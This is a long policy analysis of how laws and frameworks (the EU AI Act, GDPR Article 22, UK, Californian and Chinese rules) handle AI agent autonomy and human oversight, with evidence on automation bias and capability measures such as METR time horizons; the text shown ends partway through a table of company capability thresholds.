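The guide usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses. The deployer chooses the level, and the provider has to supply the controls it requires. In one example, a doctor must approve or adjust each insulin dose before a patient takes it, as at the AMA's Level I. Approving each dose first would be safe but impractical for many modern insulin pumps, which adjust the dose every few minutes. A more useful scale would need criteria for when review afterwards is acceptable, such as when each change is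 small and the patient can stop the pump.

AESIA also proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system is set to produce wrong answers. If it suggests a dangerous dose and the doctor approves it, the deployer learns that the doctor missed the error, which testing the software alone could not reveal. AESIA limits this mode to testing and training so that a deliberate mistake can't reach a patient.

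More detail should eventually come from harmonised standards, technical documents written at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management. The standard on human oversight was still in development. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

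### Agents and the models behind them

The Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* page argues that none is needed because the definitions of AI systems and general-purpose AI models already cover agents. An agent that talks to people is subject to the transparency rules that began to apply in August 2026, and an agent with a high-risk use will have to meet the high-risk rules. The Commission describes its views on agents as "only preliminary".

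Many agents fall under two sets of rules. If a company builds a recruitment agent on another firm's language model, the company is the agent's provider and the other firm is the model's provider. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and are strictest for models with "systemic risk". A model is in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations or the Commission designates it.

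Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation. Point (e) concerns evaluations of what a model can do, and its examples include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. The European Commission repeats both criteria on its *Recital 111* page and says that either can be decisive. A model trained with less computing power could therefore face the strictest rules partly because it works well without help.

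"Autonomy" seems to have a different meaning here than in Article 3(1), where it means a system's independence from people while it operates. A model that nobody has yet built into a product has no operator or supervisor, so its level of autonomy is most naturally read as a level of capability, meaning how much it could do unaided. The Act uses the same phrase for both meanings without explaining the change.

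The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to these rules published in July 2025, better separates the two meanings of autonomy. Its safety chapter lists the abilities to operate autonomously and to plan far ahead as capabilities that can create systemic risk. It separately lists the conditions in which a model works, including access to tools, contact with other AI systems and the level of human oversight. A capable model under close supervision would therefore raise different concerns from a weaker one with no supervision.

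Under the Code, companies should also test a model's autonomy with tools and a scaffold similar to those it will have in use, since a model that can only answer questions in a test may look much less autonomous than the agent customers will get. Suggested safeguards for agents include ways to identify them and monitor incidents. But the Code sets no common scale for autonomy, and companies define their own risk tiers and thresholds.

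### Should the Act have levels?

Nearly every candidate system meets the autonomy condition in the Act's definition, so the condition excludes very few. This weakness matters little in practice because being an AI system usually has no legal consequences by itself, and the duties depend on the risk level. A stricter test might even have done harm by excluding software that only gives advice, such as a program that ranks applicants for a recruiter to choose from.

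A more serious objection is that providers must decide for themselves how much oversight is enough. Suppose two companies sell similar hiring agents. One requires a recruiter to approve every rejection, while the other provides a weekly report and a stop button. Both companies could claim that their oversight is commensurate with the agent's autonomy, and a regulator would have no official scale for deciding which is right. If each agent wrongly marked 100 of 2,000 applicants for rejection, recruiters using the first could catch some of the mistakes before those applicants received rejections, while the second might send all 100.

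The forthcoming standards could help, but Nannini and colleagues quote a report from the Future Society, a policy organisation, which predicts that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". When the paper came out in April 2026, the EU's AI Office had not published any guidance specifically on agents. The high-risk rules do not bind providers until December 2027, though many will have to design their products well before then.

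Critics can also object that the Act treats agents with very different permissions alike. The two hiring agents are in the same class, even though one can reject applicants by itself. A recruitment agent that ranks CVs is high-risk even if it can't send an email. Outside the high-risk uses, broad permissions may not trigger any special duties. Nannini and colleagues' survey of common agents includes one that processes invoices and triggers payments, which isn't high-risk unless it also does something like judging people's creditworthiness.

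The main reply is that risk depends more on use than on autonomy. A company that lets an agent pay its bills can cap the payments, and it bears most of the loss if the agent makes a mistake. Job applicants can't limit what the software that screens them does, and they may never learn that it made an error. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal treatment should depend on where it is used, what it does to the outside world and whose rights it affects. They advise providers to start by listing all of the agent's actions, data, connected systems and affected people, instead of classifying its design.

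Classifying systems by use explains why a CV ranker can deserve stricter rules than a payment agent, but not why two agents with the same use should have the same duties when one has far more decision authority. Article 14 is supposed to address this by requiring more oversight of the more autonomous agent, so its lack of detail matters more than the Act's vague definition.

Defenders of the Act also argue that fixed levels would soon be out of date. The Act's history partly supports them, since the 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models and lawmakers had to add one before the law was finished. Agents also change in use, so a level assigned at launch could later be wrong. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

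However, scales of human involvement tend to go out of date more slowly than lists of technologies. Researchers still use a scale from 1978, and the driving levels have kept the same six numbers since 2014. The EU could also keep a scale out of the main text of the law. The Commission can already amend the list of high-risk uses under certain conditions, and it could put a scale in guidelines, which are even easier to change.

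A stronger argument against levels is that providers would try to get the lowest one. If having a human approver moved an agent into a lighter legal class, providers would have a reason to add someone who only clicks "approve". Koopman's "Level 2 loophole" in automated driving is similar. Under the draft guidelines, adding a nominal approver does not move an agent into a lighter class, because the class depends on how the agent is used.

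The EU could keep that protection and still have a scale if it used levels only to decide what oversight a high-risk system needs. For example, a standard could allow an agent to reject applicants without prior approval only if a person reviews every contested case and can reverse the decision within a day. Such a rule would belong in prEN 18229-1, the unfinished standard that covers human oversight.

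## Data-protection law and China's agent policy: which decisions a machine may take

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law older than the AI Act, has limited which decisions a machine may take alone. It covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In May 2026 the Chinese government chose a different method, sorting an AI agent's decisions into three classes. Both methods assess the decision rather than the system, so the same software may be allowed to take one decision but not another.

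### Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A streaming service's film recommendations are just as automated, but their effects aren't significant enough for the right to apply.

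An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

A yes-or-no test is weak because an employee's click might be enough to change the answer. European data-protection authorities warned organisations in 2018 guidelines against "fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber on this point, finding that its staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating several drivers' accounts.

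### A score that counted as a decision

The Court of Justice of the EU extended Article 22 much further in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and erase some of it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method, but said the weight given to each factor was a trade secret.

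The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. But the Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

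The Court's main reason was that applicants could otherwise be left without an explanation. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it. In February 2025, in a case about a refused mobile phone contract, the Court added that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used on their data, and that a complex formula doesn't meet this requirement.

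The SCHUFA judgment, like the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI, focuses on what determines the outcome rather than who formally decides. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that shortlists job applicants if the recruiter nearly always interviews the people on its list. But the Court didn't specify how strongly a decision must depend on a score, so it is unclear whether a score that settles 60% of cases qualifies, though one that settles 95% surely does.

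In November 2025, the Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

### Britain and California

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far they reached the decision by profiling, and it allows ministers to specify cases that do or don't count as meaningful involvement.

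The larger change is to when an organisation may make significant automated decisions. Article 22 prohibits them unless an exception applies. The British Act generally allows them, provided that the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them contest it, make their case and obtain human intervention. Most of the old prohibition survives only for decisions that use sensitive data.

California's privacy regulator finished its own rules in September 2025, and businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions from January 1, 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. A human's involvement takes the technology outside the rules only if that person:

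- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output along with any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

An earlier draft of California's rules also covered software whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. The regulator dropped this after businesses objected, which removed most of the overlap with the SCHUFA ruling. If the rules apply, the business must give notice before using the technology, explain a decision on request, and usually let people either opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

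### One loan refusal under three laws

Suppose that an agency's software gives a loan applicant a low credit score and the lender refuses the loan. The result depends on what happens in between:

| How the lender refuses | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects every score below a cut-off, and nobody looks | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| An officer confirms each refusal with a click | Covered | Almost certainly covered | Covered |
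| An officer studies the score and the applicant's accounts and is free to approve the loan, but nearly always follows the score | The agency's score is probably covered, even if the lender's refusal isn't | Probably not covered, although heavy reliance on profiling counts against the lender | Not covered |

The table leaves out California's exemptions for data that federal financial-privacy and credit-reporting laws regulate. These exemptions would remove many ordinary loans from the state's rules.

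The laws give different results only for the conscientious officer in the last row. California's test is about the procedure, so an auditor can check it from the officer's training, case notes and permissions. The EU's test is about the score's influence on the decision, which makes it harder to evade by adopting a procedure. Oddly, it also makes SCHUFA's legal duties depend on how closely lenders follow its scores, which they may do because the scores are accurate.

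The remedy may matter more to the applicant than the classification. In the first two rows, she could ask for a human to review the refusal in the UK, and also in the EU if the lender relies on a contract or consent. A Californian lender could offer her an appeal instead of an opt-out. A review or an appeal would let her add information that the software never had, such as a new job.

### China's three classes

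China's *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*, published on May 8, 2026, address agents directly. The Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator), the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planner) and the industry ministry issued them. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full English translation.

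Most of the 38 points in China's agent policy promote the use of agents, in fields from farming to court work. Point 6 distinguishes decisions that only the user may take, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may take by itself. Users must keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the "ultimate decision-making authority" over them. The agent must stay within what the user has authorised.

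A shop owner might, for example, let an agent compare suppliers' prices on its own, require it to ask before placing an order, and decide personally whether to sign a new lease. On the 1978 scale, the agent would be at about level 7 or higher for the comparison and level 5 for the order, and it would have no authority over the lease. Sorting decisions this way therefore avoids the problem Johnson and colleagues identified with giving a machine one level for everything it does.

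The Opinions don't contain such examples. Point 6 is an instruction to define the boundaries between the classes, but it doesn't specify where they are or who should draw them. Geopolitechs lists some of the questions this leaves open, including whether an agent may make payments, delete files, email customers or approve loans.

"Authorisation" is also unclear. It could mean approving each order, or giving a standing permission in the settings for all orders under a certain amount. With a standing permission, authorised decisions hardly differ from autonomous ones, because the agent acts alone in both.

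The user's final say is harder still to interpret. If an agent pays a fraudulent invoice overnight, the user may find out too late to get the money back. Final say could mean a chance to veto the payment beforehand, a right to reverse it afterwards, or only the ability to switch the agent off. Developers would have to build a different product for each interpretation.

Point 6 also protects only the user. When a bank's agent refuses a loan, the user is the bank, so the bank has the final say and the three classes give the applicant no protection. Article 22 instead protects the person affected by the decision, and gives the bank no protection from its own agent. China also protects the applicant, but through a different law. Article 24 of its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, lets people refuse a decision made solely by automated means if it has a major effect on their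 rights and interests.

The classes may have been left open because a list written in May 2026 might have blocked uses that turned out to be safe. Leaving them open would fit one of the Opinions' principles, which the newsletter Sinocism translates as "proceeding from the easy to the difficult and step by step". But with open classes, two companies can give their agents very different powers and both claim to follow the policy.

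### What the Opinions require in practice

Under point 11, controls depend on the sector. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators decide where agents may operate and can impose filing requirements, tests and product recalls. For office work and daily entertainment, the policy relies mostly on companies' self-assessment, platforms' rules and industry self-regulation. This approach is closer to the EU AI Act's risk levels than to a scale of autonomy.

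The justice sector has begun to set its own limits on agents. In May 2026, a Shenzhen court and three research institutions published a guide to agents in the justice system, *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (Meng and Liu, 2026). It suggests that agents could handle repetitive work such as serving documents, entering information and answering simple queries. The guide says agents must only assist, and warns that core judicial powers could improperly pass to them, leaving judges with only a nominal role.

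The Opinions set no start date or fines. Xinhua, the state news agency, describes them as "implementation guidelines" in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Companies still have binding duties under other laws, but agents are not among the technologies that Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* lists as having their own AI rules. That list includes recommendation algorithms, generative AI and humanlike AI services.

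The rules on humanlike AI, which are separate from the Opinions, show how companies react to binding requirements. Ten days before the rules took effect on July 15, 2026, Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that ByteDance and Alibaba were about to disable custom agents in their chatbots. Point 6 doesn't seem to have had a comparable effect.

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published security guidelines on July 1 for people and organisations that deploy agents, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) reports that they cover a security assessment before use and strict permission controls for as long as the agent operates. The law firm MoFo describes such guides as practical guidance, not binding regulation. TC260 also consulted until August 12 on a draft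 about how agents interact, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements*.

The three classes need permission controls, because a company can't reserve a decision for the user if its agent already has the password. But these controls don't determine which decisions to reserve.

Companies have also made voluntary commitments. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports that Baidu was among the firms involved in a July pact on personal information. In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent launched a broader convention on agents. None of the eight headings listed in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) is about which decisions an agent may take.

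Regulators do not appear to have publicly enforced the three classes by early December. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's tougher enforcement to content labelling and rules for particular sectors.

Courts may end up influencing which decisions companies let an AI agent take more than regulators do. In *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, which announces guidance for judges on AI disputes, the Supreme People's Court (2026) acknowledged that China has no dedicated AI law and that courts must apply existing ones. Providers of software such as generative AI are liable for harm only if they were at fault. But the official commentary adds that greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. A company that lets its agent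 pay invoices without approval might therefore have to show that it took more care than one whose agent needs approval first. This gives companies a financial reason to consider which decisions an agent should take alone, even though no regulator has drawn that boundary.

### Acts that no agent may perform

*A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) proposes that EU contract law attach a definite consequence to crossing the boundary between decisions a machine may take and those it may not. By default, a contract would remain valid even if no human reviewed what the agent did, and it would normally bind whoever deployed the agent. The proposal then adds two kinds of limit to this default.

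One option is a statutory list of transactions that agents may not conclude, or may conclude only with extra safeguards. The list could include sales of a company's core assets, changes to its corporate structure, and commitments above a fixed value, such as €1 million. German law already limits human representatives in a similar way. Even a representative with a general power to act for a business can't sell the whole business or its land. AI agents carry the further risk of prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions that hijack the agent.

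The other limit is an "authority traffic light". The deployer would choose one of several standard grades of authority for its agent and show that grade to humans as a colour and to other machines as a digital certificate. Limits that the deployer did not disclose would not affect outsiders.

Suppose a manufacturer tells its purchasing agent to spend no more than €50,000, and the agent orders €80,000 of steel. If the limit appears only in the agent's private instructions, the manufacturer has to pay. If the agent's certificate shows the limit, the supplier should have known, and the order isn't binding. If the agent tries to sell the manufacturer's only factory, a statutory list could make the sale invalid whatever the certificate shows.

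This is much more precise than point 6. A court could apply it, and the other party can find out in advance what the agent is allowed to do. The Chinese text concerns the relationship between users and their agents, and doesn't cover what happens to a supplier who deals in good faith with an agent that has exceeded its authority.

The proposal has gaps too. A value threshold doesn't stop an agent from making a hundred purchases of €20,000 each, or €2 million in total, so the law would also need a limit on totals. Most everyday decisions are far below any likely threshold and would depend on the grade the deployer chose.

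Hacker and Holweg illustrate the traffic light with a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. They suggest that the chatbot could have displayed a label showing that it had authority to give information and sell ordinary tickets but not to grant discounts, which would have made its statements about discounts void. But the tribunal held the airline liable for negligently giving misleading information, and the chatbot would still have had authority to give information. If the label had changed the result, the customer would have borne the cost of the airline's mistake.

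The scheme would work better between machines than with customers, because a supplier's software can check a certificate on every order, while a grieving customer is unlikely to study a coloured label.

### Whether people really check

Laws whose application depends on human involvement, and policies that reserve decisions for the user, are based on the assumption that human judgement contributes something to the decision. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1990s in experiments on automation bias, or over-reliance on machines.

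In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65% of the time.

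Training helps less than one might hope. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 images. The results depended heavily on the suggestion:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
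| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

All of these people would probably pass California's test for human involvement, because they could interpret the output, had the image in front of them, and were free to disagree. The experiment involved no real patients, and a good product would be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. But rarer errors aren't necessarily easier to catch, since people have more reason to trust a system that is nearly always right.

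Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The third group were civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert, which is evidence against the idea that people defer especially to machines. The finding offers less reassurance about human oversight, because a reviewer who defers to any confident advice will still miss the software's mistakes.

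*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports more encouraging results from real decisions at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could also check the score against information from the call and official records, which a loan officer who sees only the score cannot do.

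How often reviewers overrule software is a poor measure of whether they are really involved. Suppose software decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 50 wrong. If reviewers correct one mistake in five, they fix 10. If they also wrongly overturn 1% of the 950 correct decisions, they add about 10 new mistakes. Changing about 20 decisions looks like active oversight, but the lender's accuracy is about the same as before. A reviewer who never overrules excellent software, on the other hand, may be doing the job properly.

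A regulator would learn more by watching how reviewers handle cases with known right answers. Spain's AI agency has proposed a similar approach that uses deliberate errors during training.

### Does oversight make bad systems acceptable?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 policies from around the world and argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Some of the policies restricted solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does, while others required officials to keep their discretion or to be meaningfully involved.

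He argues first that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and knowing when to overrule it. He also argues that having a human nominally in charge lets a government adopt an algorithm it would otherwise struggle to defend. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who approved the output, not on the agency that bought the system or the company that sold it.

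A welfare office might, for example, buy software that wrongly flags many claims as fraudulent. A law that banned such errors would force the office to fix the software or stop using it. If the law only requires a caseworker to review each flag, the office can use the software as it is, and a caseworker with 80 files a day becomes responsible for its mistakes.

Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use an algorithm. Before adopting one, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed.

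The hotline study is the best evidence against the empirical step, since it found people catching real errors at work. But it is also consistent with Green's proposal, because an agency could present results like these as evidence. It does rule out the stronger conclusion that human review is always ineffective.

Designers can also make review more effective. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways of forcing people to think before accepting an AI's suggestion, such as having them make a decision before seeing it. In their experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than adding explanations did, but didn't eliminate it. People liked the most effective designs least, so a company that chooses a review screen based on staff preferences might well pick a less effective one.

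Lawmakers could build on this without first settling what "meaningful" means. They could require lenders to show that their officers record a provisional view before seeing the score. Hacker and Holweg suggest minimum review intervals and written records for autonomous agents in high-risk uses. These measures would not prove that a reviewer's judgement is good, but they would make it harder to keep a reviewer in name only.

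Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. An applicant who can appeal to a person gets a hearing from somebody who has to give reasons. Review on request also differs from approving every case, because the reviewer knows that something may be wrong and can compare the applicant's account with the score. The experiments with gauges and mammograms didn't test this kind of review. But review on request helps only people who know about the decision and have the time to challenge it.

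The political step in Green's argument is harder to answer. Under Article 22, a lender that adds a genuine reviewer takes its decision outside the rule, so the applicant can lose her right to contest it under that article just when the lender claims that a human has made it fairer. The SCHUFA ruling partly closes this gap for scores that an outside agency supplies, but the British and Californian tests leave it open. Lawmakers could close it by giving people the right to an explanation and an appeal whenever software heavily influences a decision, whether or not an employee approved it.

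China's three classes have a similar weakness. If an agent asks for authorisation 50 times a day, its user may soon approve everything, and the developer can cite that approval when something goes wrong. Reserving fewer decisions for the user might protect the user better, if those are the decisions where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

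## Capability levels: research scales and company safety thresholds

The laws on automated decisions depend on what the software decides and whether a person takes part. Neither is settled when a company has just trained a new AI model, but the company can already test what the model can do. Capability levels grade these abilities, and since 2023 the largest AI developers have promised extra safeguards for models that reach certain levels.

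### Levels of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Researchers disagree about where it begins, so in November 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a series of grades called "Levels of AGI". The grades are based on performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with humans, and generality, meaning the range of tasks it does that well. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which compares definitions of AGI, likens the approach to the driving levels.

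The performance levels compare a system mostly with skilled adults. The examples below, some of which also appear in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), are narrow systems that each do one kind of task:

| Level | Standard | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
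| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as Emerging AGI and placed no system at any higher level of AGI. Models have since improved so much that these ratings are only of historical interest.

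A separate autonomy scale runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an agent. Morris and colleagues argued that rising capability makes the higher levels of autonomy possible but doesn't require anyone to use them, much as ExxonMobil's framework treats capability as the upper limit on what a system is permitted to do.

The weak point of Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) is measurement. To show that a system beats 90% of skilled adults, a tester needs a list of tasks and a group of adults, and the paper provided neither. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from the same company, describes the earlier paper as only a first step. The new framework proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match, so that testers know what to test.

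The grades may also be less neutral than they seem. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) places them among definitions that start from "seemingly neutral goals", such as giving researchers a common language. But whoever picks the tasks decides which human abilities count as intelligence. The same system would get a very different grade on a list full of programming problems than on one that included calming an angry customer.

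### A scale for agents, adapted from cars

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted the six driving levels to AI agents in general. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and call whoever directs the agent its principal. The last column of this table applies their levels to a hypothetical bookkeeping agent:

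| Level | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A.0, none | Acts only as the principal dictates | Enters the figures it is given |
| A.1, restricted | Does one task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Sorts receipts |
| A.2, partial | Does a range of tasks; the principal stays engaged, ready to take control | Also matches invoices while an accountant watches |
| A.3, intermediate | Does most tasks, but needs input for critical decisions | Asks whether to write off a debt |
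| A.4, high | Does everything in certain circumstances | Handles all domestic invoices; an accountant oversees foreign ones |
| A.5, full | Does everything without oversight | Runs the accounts alone |

Although the two scales share a format, a driver at SAE level 3 has to take over when the system prompts them to, while the accountant at A.3 only answers a question and the agent carries on.

The scale also mixes two measurements, because most of its definitions cover both what the agent can do and what the principal does. Suppose the bookkeeping agent could run the accounts alone, but its owner insists on deciding every write-off. The agent would be at A.5 based on its ability but at A.3 based on how it is used, and the table doesn't specify which level applies. The phrase "all tasks" is also difficult to apply, because someone has to define it separately for each agent, whereas SAE could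 define the dynamic driving task once for every car.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade generality, the complexity of an agent's goals, and "efficacy", which is how much the agent can change its surroundings. An agent with a limited set of actions is at efficacy level E.1 in a simulation and E.3 if it controls physical equipment, even if both versions use the same model. Lassiter and Bent's survey of agent definitions covers many of the same topics.

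They argue that grades are useful in practice because, without them, regulators may apply one standard to very different agents, which would burden harmless ones and leave gaps in the oversight of dangerous ones. They also argue that full autonomy, the top grade, is undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited, and it is reliably aligned, meaning that it pursues what its principals intend.

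### How METR measures a time horizon

These scales have names for their levels but no test that would place a particular model on them. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has come closest to supplying one. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its "time horizon", which expresses an AI's ability as the length of task it can complete. The method has four steps:

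1. **Time skilled humans.** METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so successful times of one hour and four hours would give two hours.
2. **Run the AI.** An agent attempts each task several times, and a program scores the result as a success or a failure.
3. **Fit a curve.** The curve predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
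4. **Read off the 50% point.** The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon.

The original suite had 170 tasks. One of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, is to pick out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names. A longer task, which takes eight hours, is to make a program for testing financial trades run about 30 times faster.

The curve is a logistic function. The chance of success is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), where *x* = *b* × log<sub>2</sub>(*h* / *t*), *h* is the horizon, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *b* is the slope. The slope determines how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length.

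Take an agent with a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. A 1-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so *x* is 1.2 and the chance of success is about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, so *x* is −1.2:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
| 64 hours | 8% |

The same curve crosses 80% at about 48 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. That ratio is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the curve still held at 99%, the agent would be that reliable only on tasks of about one minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few faulty tasks could change the result.

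METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that the hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is for a human. People often misread them as how long an agent can run by itself, but agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than humans do. An agent that solves a thousand one-hour maths problems has still only done one-hour tasks, because many short tasks don't count as a long one.

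The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is an average across tasks, and the chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again after a failure would often produce another failure.

### The latest estimates

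Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Over that period the horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

In January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged task suite contained relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a statistical mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Since May, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

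On November 20, 2026, METR published a new assessment with longer, more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Assuming a 40-hour working week, a one-week horizon is more than 20 times o3's a year and a half earlier.

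The human times are themselves uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and found that METR had no valid human measurement for 29% of them and relied on an expert's figure instead. It also found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

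*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but individual horizons changed much more, rising by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts.

The trend is therefore much more reliable than the figure for any one model. This is a problem for safety policies, because a company has to decide whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

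### What the companies promised

A capability threshold is a test result or ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which developers specify in advance the abilities that would create intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, points out that such commitments suit people with quite different expectations of AI, because they impose a burden only if the abilities appear.

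The early thresholds for autonomy were mostly about a model escaping and sustaining itself. Later ones concentrate on AI research:

| Company | Early threshold | Later threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early signs that a model could replicate itself (September 2023) | Overall AI progress at twice its fastest earlier pace, plausibly because of AI (July 2026) |
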